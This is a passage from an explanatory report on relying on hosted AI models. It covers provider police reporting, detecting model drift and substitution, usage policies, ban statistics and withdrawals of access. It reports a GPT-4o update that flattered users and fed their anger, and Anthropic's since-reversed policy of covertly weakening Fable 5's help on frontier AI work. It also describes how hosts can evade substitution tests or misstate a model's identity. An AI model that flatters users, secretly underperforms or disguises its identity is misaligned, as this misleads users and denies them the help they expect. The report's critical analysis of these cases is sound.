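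The main argument against readier reporting is that it would catch many innocent people. Suppose a service has 200 million users, 200 of whom are planning an attack, and its checks flag 90% of those 200 and one in 10,000 of the others. It would flag 180 people who were planning attacks and about 20,000 who were not, or about 110 innocent people for each attacker. Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but they must guess at intent from text, and novelists and people in distress also write about violence. Some users who need help may also stop asking for it if they expect a visit from the police.

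A high threshold reduces these errors but misses early warnings. A test of imminent risk was likely to miss an attack that was eight months away. Within weeks of the shooting, OpenAI said it would have alerted the police under its revised rules, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). Yet in April it still described its trigger for reporting as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". That wording had hardly changed, so it gives users little idea of when OpenAI would report them.

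Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the underlying problem is the lack of independent authority over these companies. His point holds whether one thinks OpenAI reports too little or too much. A legal duty to report above a public threshold, along with a published count of reports, would at least let outsiders see how a company uses its discretion over what to report. The headline figures on OpenAI's transparency page include child-safety reports but not police referrals over violence.

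### Questions to put to a provider

Customers can check a few things for themselves. Anthropic's API customers can see in their privacy settings whether zero retention is on. Individuals can ask for a copy of their data, and OpenAI completed almost all of the 1.63 million such requests it received in 2024, according to OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). For the rest, a business should get written answers to these questions:

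- Which company stores our requests and answers, and in which country?
- How long do you keep them for each model and feature we use, and what do you keep under zero retention?
- What happens to a flagged request, and will you tell us about the flag?
- Who can read our data, and can we see a record of each time they do?
- Do you analyse our data in bulk, and for what purposes?
- Can you change these terms when you release a new model, and how much notice will we get?
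- Will you tell us before you give our data to a government or a litigant?
- When do you report a user to the police without a legal demand, and how often did you do so last year?

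## Detecting changes in a hosted model

Customers can see a hosted model's answers, though not what the provider stores, so they have some chance of noticing when the provider changes the model. That chance depends on the kind of change. A provider may announce that it is retiring a model, update one without telling anyone, or break one by accident. It may also serve a cheaper model under the same name, or alter the answers only for certain users or topics.

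### Retirements, updates and faults

When a provider announces that it is retiring a model, customers don't have to detect the change, but they may be unable to stop it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users had told OpenAI that they needed more time to move their work, or that they preferred the older model's warmth. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If ChatGPT had at least 200 million users, that was at least 200,000 people.

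More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*), but this time OpenAI went ahead and removed it from ChatGPT. Several wrongful-death lawsuits had mentioned the model, so low use may not have been the only reason for removing it. API customers kept their access for the time being, and some ChatGPT users tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

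GPT-4o also changed while keeping its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. An update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter them, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI did not announce it, because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its tests had looked good and a small trial group had liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

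Answers can also get worse while the weights stay the same. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about AI, recorded a reply that Jason Clinton of Anthropic made that year to complaints about Claude. Clinton said that every server loaded the same unchanging file and that Anthropic saw nowhere drift could happen. But in August and September 2025, three faults elsewhere in Anthropic's systems made Claude's answers worse.

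One fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of them, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Another fault put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third sometimes discarded the most likely next token.

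The damage depended on where customers got the model. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers, while on Amazon Bedrock the fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand. Its evaluations had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic's privacy rules had also kept engineers from reading the conversations that went wrong. Limits on staff access, which customers may want for confidentiality, can therefore make faults harder to find. In *Model output quality* (2025), its record of the incident, Anthropic thanked users for the detailed reports that helped it find the bugs.

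Sometimes only the software around the model changes. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and on 16 April it added an instruction that limited some of the model's messages to 25 words, according to LeadDev. Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April. The API was unaffected, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Customers therefore need to test the product they use, since a firm that tested Claude through the API would have found nothing wrong while its programmers had problems with Claude Code.

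### Measuring drift

An early study of drift also shows that such tests can easily mislead. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. The version of the study they examined had tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers, all of them prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. It was bad at the task in both months, and only its usual guess had changed. The study had also marked down the June version's code because the model put extra text around it, without checking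 whether the code was correct. In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou, one of the study's authors, told Scientific American that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right about ability, but a customer may care more about behaviour. A program that expects only code will fail if the model adds an introduction, even if the code is good. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this, and thought it made it hard to build reliable products on hosted models.

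A hosted model's behaviour can still change while its API name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice in 2026, two months apart and under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI can point that name to a newer version whenever it chooses, whereas a snapshot's name refers to one fixed version.

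The translation agency could build its own test from passages whose correct translations it knows. It would run the test at regular intervals, with the same instructions and settings, and record the share of passages translated correctly. A few changed results would be weak evidence that the model had changed, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. In the 2023 study, the same version gave a different answer on a second attempt 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

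The number of passages the agency needs depends on how small a change it wants to catch. A standard approximation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of test items in each period, and p₁ and p₂ are the model's accuracy before and after. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂. For a fall from 90% to 85%, n is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680, so the agency would want roughly 700 items per period, and far more to detect a smaller change.

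| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Items needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | About 200 |
| 90% | 85% | About 680 |
| 90% | 88% | About 3,800 |
| 90% | 89% | About 14,700 |

The formula assumes different items in each period. The agency can usually use fewer items if it reuses the same ones, because it can look only at those whose result changed. If 7.5% of passages went from pass to fail and 2.5% went from fail to pass, accuracy would again fall by five points, but about 310 passages would be enough.

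### Catching a cheaper substitute

A host that compresses a model's weights, or sends requests to a smaller model, may still charge for the one it advertised. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this that needs only the model's answers. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers to each. The test scores the similarity of any two answers to a prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token, or the same character if the host returns only text. It then calculates a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

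MMD = average similarity within the trusted answers + average similarity within the host's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, answers should be about as similar between the sets as within them, and the MMD should be close to zero. The tester works out how large the MMD would get by chance if the models were identical, and reports a difference only if the measured MMD is unusually large by comparison.

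In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting compression or a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the text. It was much less likely to detect a mild form of compression that stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial versions of four Llama models, from nine companies, in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights, and each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's versions failed every time, and one differed from the weights about as much as a different company's model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. The flagged companies were not necessarily cheating, since a watermark or a wrongly applied setting can also make a version fail. A large difference also doesn't always mean worse answers. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed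 every test, though the researchers had not told it about the work before publishing.

Customers of a closed model don't have the weights, so they can't make a trusted copy. They can save its answers and compare them with later ones, which could reveal a change, but not whether the model was the advertised one to begin with.

A host that expects testing can often evade it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that when a host used a compressed model for a random 20% of requests, the MMD test did no better than chance. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so the agency has good reason to keep its test passages private. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, since a hidden instruction can make it give another name. The probabilities the model assigned to each token are much better evidence,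 but many hosts don't provide them. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method works reliably against a determined host, and looked instead to attestation, in which hardware proves what software a server is running.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a later test from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to detect hosts that replace only some answers. The tester runs the advertised model and measures how improbable each of the host's answers would be under it. Honest hosts use different settings, which tend to shift all these measurements together, so the test corrects for that shift and then counts the answers that are still very improbable.

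With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, the *API-TAIL* test had at least a 69% chance of detecting that 10% of a model's answers had been substituted, in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 apparently honest services. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, also limited to 200 requests, never detected the 10% substitutions it was tried on. In one setting, however, the *API-TAIL* test never detected that a model's previous release was supplying 10% of the answers.

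It also needs the model's weights, so it can't be used on Claude or ChatGPT. For closed models, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares a reseller's answers with a statistical fingerprint taken from a reference service. It covers 16 models, including some from the Claude and GPT families. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from one-token answers, using quirks such as picking certain numbers more often when asked for a random one. Such tests may expose a dishonest reseller, but they are less useful against the developer of a closed model, which also supplies the genuine version a tester would use for comparison.

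### The hidden limits on Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in the system card, a 319-page report on the model's abilities and safety, that the model would give weaker help with developing the most advanced language models. The original passage, which Willison (2026) reproduced, gave as examples the systems that prepare and run large-scale training, and the design of AI chips. Users would get no notice when the limits applied, so they could not tell whether a particular answer had been weakened.

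The passage named three possible methods. Anthropic could modify the prompt or use steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. It could also use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves most of the original ones unchanged. Anthropic can apply any of these to selected requests without replacing the main model.

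These limits on model development were separate from Fable 5's safeguard against distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Anthropic planned to tell users when the safeguards for distillation, biology or cybersecurity took effect, so only the limits on model development were invisible.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) offers the defence that Claude could speed up other developers building equally dangerous systems, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anthropic was unsure how serious this risk was. It added that its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models, and that technical enforcement would avoid helping the developers most willing to break those terms.

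Critics objected within hours. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, and that this would widen the imbalance of power. On 10 June Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the limits visible, and a spokesperson admitted, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic revised the system card the next day. Under the new policy, it visibly refuses flagged requests or sends them to a less capable model, as it does with its other classifiers.

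In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the original policy a serious mistake but thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this kind of work, even if some were competitive. Whether to restrict the work is a separate question from whether to hide the restriction. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may abandon a good idea. Making the limits visible solved that problem but didn't answer Howard's objection, because the limits stayed.

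Customers would have struggled to find the limits by testing. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If the agency's 700 test items were a random sample of all traffic, the chance that at least one was affected would be about 19%. If accuracy on the affected requests fell from 90% to zero, overall accuracy would fall by 0.027 percentage points. According to the earlier formula, detecting that drop would take about 19 million items per period.

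Looking for individual suspicious answers is more efficient. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the number of requests needed as:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here ε is the share of requests affected, q is the chance that an affected answer shows a recognisable sign, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing every sign. If ε is 0.0003, δ is 5% and every affected answer shows a sign, m is about 10,000. If only one in ten does, m rises to about 100,000.

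A tester who guessed the topic could do much better by asking only about training large models, since far more of those requests would be affected. But the limits were in place from launch, so the tester would have had no earlier answers to compare, and a weak answer might have meant only that the question was hard. The critics learned about the limits from Anthropic's own document.

### Promises about training and promises about use

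Several developers publish documents describing how their models should behave. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that such documents offer little protection if they apply only to training. Anthropic's constitution for Claude states that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is not doing so. The hidden limits on Fable 5 plausibly led the model to give weaker help without disclosing it, even though that aim had not changed.

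The same methods could make a model less honest about a sensitive topic or bias it towards a company or government. A provider could target a political party's supporters, or a single person. Governments could also press companies to make such changes, as they have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech. Forethought thinks these changes would be much easier to hide than changes to a model's training aims, because a provider can switch them on and off quickly and for very few people.

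Forethought proposes that AI companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter or degrade answers under certain conditions, and that they describe any disclosed ones prominently. Employees could then reasonably blow the whistle on a company that broke the pledge. Companies could also replace their model specifications with "system specs", which would cover everything that shapes an answer, including classifiers and added instructions. Forethought admits that voluntary promises give rather weak protection and expects that companies will later need outside verification.

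A pledge that banned only undisclosed interventions would have allowed the Fable 5 limits, because Anthropic had disclosed them in its system card. It is unclear whether that disclosure would have met a requirement of prominence. A stronger pledge would require a notice with every affected answer, but these notices would also show people trying to evade a safeguard which requests it catches. Anthropic already accepts this risk for biology and cyberattacks, where a successful evasion could do great harm, so it is hard to see why the risk should be too high for other topics. Such a pledge would also have to cover the instructions that Anthropic can add to a request when it suspects spam or malware.

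## Reading usage policies and how they are enforced

A usage policy is a provider's published rules on what people may do with its models. The provider writes these rules alone, and they bind everyone who opens an account. A service with more than 200 million users has more people under its rules than all but a handful of countries do. When Anthropic placed hidden limits on Fable 5, it was enforcing a rule already in its terms.

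Other documents bind customers too. If the translation agency buys Claude directly, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit it to supported countries and add terms for particular services. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement, a customer's order form overrides everything else, and the usage policies rank last. Most later changes to the rules apply to customers who ordered through an automated page but not to orders that both sides have signed. A large firm can therefore negotiate an exemption from a rule that binds the agency.

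### What providers forbid

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and sorted their bans into 127 categories. Anthropic named 69 of them, OpenAI 46 and Meta 44, while the average was about 20 for closed developers and 24.5 for open ones. A longer list is not necessarily stricter, because all 30 developers banned illegal content in general. More developers named misinformation (26) than child abuse material (21), which Klyman took as a sign that some cared more about their reputation than about harm or legal liability. But some may not have named child abuse material because their ban on illegal content already covers it.

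The policies also differed a good deal. Amazon's cloud division sold models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the categories. Two Chinese developers, Baidu and DeepSeek, forbade content "overthrowing the socialist system". Nine startups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, restricted political content such as campaigning, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not.

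The table compares the current rules of three providers with Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest of the three. Meta's licence bans military use, but in November 2024 the New York Times reported that Meta had made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors.

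| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses include | Weapons, fraud, political campaigning, social scoring | Weapons, fraud, tracking people without consent, censorship for governments | Malware, fraud, hate speech, tracking people without consent | Military use, fraud, running critical infrastructure |
| Building competing models | Forbidden, including preparing data for someone else's model | Forbidden, and training any model on Claude's answers needs permission | Forbidden in 2024, by Klyman's count | Training on Llama's answers allowed since July 2024 |
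| Exceptions | Approved partners, case by case | Some governments, and vetted security and life-science users | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where public benefits outweigh the harm | US national security agencies and contractors |
| Notice of changes | 30 days if the change is material | 30 days for business terms, no fixed period for consumers | None promised in the policy | New licences come with new models |
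| Grounds for termination | Breach, legal need or, for consumers, risk of harm | Breach or legal need, or any other reason with 30 days' notice (businesses) or a refund (subscribers) | Restrictions after repeated violations | Breach, after which the user must delete the model |
| Appeal | To OpenAI | To Anthropic | To Google | None in the licence |

Since Klyman's survey, some uses that were banned outright have become allowed under certain conditions. In 2024, both OpenAI and Anthropic restricted legal and financial advice. OpenAI now allows tools that give such advice if a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review advice or decisions in eleven areas, including credit and immigration, and the people affected must be told that AI was involved. An insurer can let Claude approve a claim without this review, but a qualified person must review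 any decision to refuse one.

Rules on government use have moved in a similar direction. OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. It now forbids national security, intelligence and police work unless it has approved the customer and the use, and it rules out mass domestic surveillance even then. Anthropic may write looser limits into a government's contract if it judges the safeguards adequate. As a result, readers of the published policies can't tell what either company has privately allowed a government agency to do.

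### Bans on building competitors

In Klyman's survey, 22 of the 30 developers forbade customers to train other models on their models' answers or to build a competing service. OpenAI has since made its ban much more detailed. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover consumers, contain a single line about developing competing models. Under OpenAI's November 2026 usage policies, customers also may not use its models to score answers, write training tasks or filter data for any model intended as a substitute for OpenAI's, even if somebody else trains it. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents this as a clarification of existing restrictions.

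These bans affect more than rival AI laboratories. Suppose the agency has paid for 100,000 translations and wants to train its own small model on them so that it no longer needs its provider. Under either company's terms, the agency would own the translations, but Anthropic would have to authorise the training, and OpenAI could object that the new model was a substitute for its service. The exception in OpenAI's 2025 agreement would not help, since it covers only customised versions of OpenAI's models and models that sort or classify data for the customer's own use.

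OpenAI justifies its ban by saying that training on its models' answers can transfer their abilities without their safeguards. This is a serious concern for a model that could help with cyberattacks, but a small translation model poses little danger with or without safeguards. A better reason for the wider ban is that developers spend heavily on training and would have less incentive to invest if competitors could copy the results cheaply. Klyman objects that such bans limit the supply of training data and concentrate the market. Meta's decision to allow training on Llama's answers, which Klyman thought might be a bid for market share, shows that at least one large developer could do without the ban.

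OpenAI now also requires its approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models. Some of these services let customers switch between AI developers through one account, so the requirement gives OpenAI some control over services that make it easier for customers to leave.

### From a flag to an appeal

Suppose the agency is translating the court file of a drug-trafficking trial, and a classifier flags a passage about how the defendants made the drug. Claude's safeguards may block the answer, though Anthropic accepts that a block alone doesn't indicate a violation. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the agency, slow down or limit its use, or suspend or end its access.

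The companies describe different thresholds for acting against a user. Anthropic can act on suspicion alone. OpenAI can suspend a consumer if it "determines" that the person broke the rules or that their use could cause harm. Google notifies users once it has confirmed a violation and may restrict them if they repeat it, according to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. None of the three explains how strong the evidence must be. Google's penalty can be the broadest, because it may restrict the person's whole Google account, which often holds their email and photographs.

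Business customers are also responsible for what their users do. Anthropic can suspend the agency for something one of its clients did. Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but accepts no liability for the agency's losses. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend the offending user, and can suspend the user itself if the customer is slow to act.

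Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) lets the company close an account without notice, and without owing a refund, if it believes the user broke the terms. To appeal, the user logs in with the banned account and fills in a form, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. The form goes to the Safeguards Team, which also runs the detection systems. Users can still export their data while they wait.

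OpenAI and Google also decide appeals themselves, though some laws, notably in the EU, require them to give reasons and hear complaints. A ChatGPT user who loses an appeal can usually go only to private arbitration or a small claims court, unless they opted out of arbitration within 30 days of opening the account. In most cases OpenAI's terms cap its liability at $100 or the past year's payments for the service, whichever is greater, so a business that depends on its account gains much more from winning an appeal than from winning a claim.

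Meta has far less power to enforce its licence, since it can't monitor downloaded copies. Klyman also notes that courts may find that copyright doesn't protect model weights, which would undermine the licence. Companies will probably obey the licence anyway to avoid legal risk, but someone who wants to commit fraud won't.

### What the ban figures show

Klyman found little public information on enforcement. Of 14 developers that contributed to a set of transparency reports, 8 disclosed whether users could appeal enforcement decisions and 7 disclosed whether they gave reasons for them. Google disclosed that it had taken no action under its generative AI policy.

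Anthropic now publishes totals for bans and appeals every six months. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. It reversed 10.6% of appealed bans, or 0.37% of all bans.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
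| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic's totals don't separate the reasons for the bans, which can include opening an account from an unsupported country. A wave of automated sign-ups, a stricter rule or a worse classifier could explain the rise.

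The reversal rate can't settle how many bans were wrong, because most banned users never appeal and reviewers make mistakes too. If reviewers overturn only wrong bans, then:

wrong bans = overturned bans / (a × c)

Here a is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and c is the share of their appeals that succeed. If all of them appealed and every appeal succeeded, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts. If only one in ten appealed and half of those appeals succeeded, it wrongly banned 840,000, or 7.4% of the total. Both figures are consistent with a reversal rate of 10.6%. The true number could be below 42,000 if Anthropic reinstated some users who had broken the rules.

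A low reversal rate is equally ambiguous, since it might mean that the bans were careful or that the reviewers rarely admit mistakes. An independent audit would be more informative. If auditors checked 1,000 random bans and found 20 wrong, the estimated error rate would be about 2%, give or take 0.9 percentage points, or roughly 130,000 to 330,000 wrongly banned accounts in the first half of 2026. The audit would test only whether Anthropic had followed its own rules, not whether the rules were fair.

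### Governing private work

In *The New Governors* (2018), the legal scholar Kate Klonick described social media platforms as private governors of online speech. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter had written detailed rules, trained people to apply them and revised them under pressure from users, governments and the press. The platforms had a commercial interest in keeping users, but users had little direct say. AI providers resemble the platforms in most of these ways.

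A company's usage policies can restrain powerful customers, sometimes faster than the law does. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company examined its own business records, though not the stored data. Although no court had ordered it to act, it announced about seven weeks after the report that it had ended some storage and AI services to the unit.

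But Microsoft acted only after journalists exposed the surveillance, and it kept other contracts with the Israeli military. The Guardian also reported that the unit had quickly moved its data elsewhere. A powerful customer can also retaliate, as the Pentagon did in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic over use limits. The Microsoft case is still good evidence that private rules can help, since the company withdrew services from a state's military over the treatment of people who were not Microsoft customers.

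The objection is that the people affected by the rules did not choose who makes them. Klyman argues that developers' rules largely reflect their own legal, political and reputational risks, and that individual users cannot negotiate them. Cautious rules can also block useful work. A ban on content about illegal drugs, for example, may stop a charity from writing safety advice for people who use them. Anthropic once surveyed Americans about how a model should behave and trained a model on the results, but Klyman thinks such exercises are not enough to make the companies' authority legitimate. Anthropic could still choose whether to hold the survey and what to do with the answers.

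Klonick's comparison also has an important limit, because a model provider governs private work as well as public speech. A platform can justify removing a post by the harm it might do to people who see it. The agency's draft translation may have no reader outside the agency, but the provider still has to scan it to enforce the rules. Public pressure is also weaker, because usually only the customer sees a blocked translation, whereas other people can notice and object when a platform removes a well-known post. Social media platforms seldom compete with the people who post on them, but an AI provider may sell the same service as its customer while also writing the rules on how that customer can compete.

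## Estimating the risk that a provider withdraws or rations access

A provider that competes with a customer can also stop selling to it. The translation agency needs to estimate how likely that is, how much warning it would get, and what it would lose while it moved to another model. It needs a separate estimate for withdrawals that a government orders or requests, such as that of Fable 5 in June 2026, because these depend on politics and can affect a provider's customers all at once.

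### Five decisions to withdraw access

Between June 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made at least five well-publicised decisions of this kind.

| Date | Provider and customer | Stated reason | Notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Anthropic and Windsurf, a programming tool | OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and computing capacity was short | Less than a week | Free users lost direct access; paid users had a newer Claude model by 16 July |
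| August 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI | OpenAI's engineers had broken Anthropic's terms | None reported | OpenAI kept access only for benchmarking and safety tests |
| September 2025 | Anthropic and firms under Chinese control | Legal and security risks | None announced | The ban also covered subsidiaries outside China |
| April 2026 | Anthropic and subscribers who used other companies' agent software | Subscriptions were not designed for such heavy use | About a day | Subscribers could continue if they paid extra |
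| August 2026 | OpenAI and Cursor, a programming tool | OpenAI did not trust Cursor's new owner to keep to its terms | 76 days | The cut-off never took effect |

The agency can't estimate from five famous cases what share of customers lose service in a year. The cases are better evidence of what leads a provider to withdraw or ration access. In three of them, the customer either developed rival models or was joining a company that did. Ownership also mattered in the Chinese case, because Anthropic excluded any firm more than half owned by companies from places it does not serve.

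Windsurf offers its users models from several developers. In its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf said it was losing nearly all the capacity it bought directly from Anthropic for three Claude models. Other hosts could supply some, but not enough at such short notice. Windsurf therefore removed free users' direct access to these models, which they could then use only with their own API keys, and offered a Google model at a 25% discount. An earlier sign of trouble was that Windsurf did not get direct access to Claude 4 at launch, although rival tools did, according to the news site The American Bazaar.

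Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* (2025). He also mentioned limited computing resources. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf then fell through, and about six weeks after Anthropic cut access, Windsurf's paid users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. That timing suggests that ownership mattered most, though Anthropic was also adding capacity.

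OpenAI lost its own access to Claude that summer. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), its engineers had been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build a competing product. OpenAI replied that it was comparing Claude's performance with its own models', which it called standard industry practice. A developer can hardly build a competitive model without such comparisons, so it is hard to separate testing a rival's product from using it to compete, and in this case Anthropic decided what counted as competing.

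The April 2026 case most closely resembles what an ordinary customer might face, because it did not involve rivalry between laboratories. Programs such as OpenClaw, which run an AI agent for hours, had let subscribers get far more work out of Claude for a flat monthly fee than Anthropic had planned for. Anthropic then stopped including that use in the fee. Customers could still use the model, but those whose businesses relied on the flat fee had about a day to find the money to pay more.

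### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor sells programmers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in one code editor. In April 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year, or to pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). SpaceX had recently absorbed xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models. In June SpaceX confirmed that it would buy Cursor's parent company with stock, Nusca (2026) reported in *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*. The purchase closed on 14 August.

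Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the Cursor contract and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives two reasons: Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The Cursor contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of control, and OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided. It also refused to supply Cursor with future models, starting with Astra.

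Neither ground concerned anything Cursor had done, but OpenAI could plausibly worry that its models' outputs would be used to train Grok. Cursor produces such outputs in bulk, for tasks that Grok needs to learn, and it now had the same owner as Grok. Musk had acknowledged that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI's outputs, according to *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), an analysis by the market research firm IDC. But IDC also expected the withdrawal to strengthen OpenAI's own programming tool, Codex, by removing a leading alternative. As with the limits on Fable 5, either motive could explain the decision.

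Cursor had other models to fall back on. Its co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5%, though he had an obvious interest in making the loss look small. Grok 4.5, which Cursor had helped to develop, was available on every plan. Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that within hours Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

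Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own API keys, but this would have preserved only part of the product. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, lists features that a customer's own key does not cover, including automatic model selection, cloud agents, and Cursor's code autocomplete.

OpenAI extended its 12 November deadline for cutting off access, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement (Dunya News, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026). Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. In return, OpenAI got stronger protections over how SpaceX may use its models and their outputs. OpenAI also credited technical progress by the two teams, according to Constantin (*OpenAI reverses Cursor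 cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, 2026).

The agreement is some evidence that OpenAI was sincerely worried about its outputs, since a company that only wanted to hurt a competitor would not have given that competitor a stronger model. The evidence isn't conclusive, because neither company disclosed the financial terms. The refusal to supply Astra seems to have had more effect than the cut-off. OpenAI had released Astra by September, so customers who relied on Cursor's own supply apparently waited more than two months for it.

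### Hold-up

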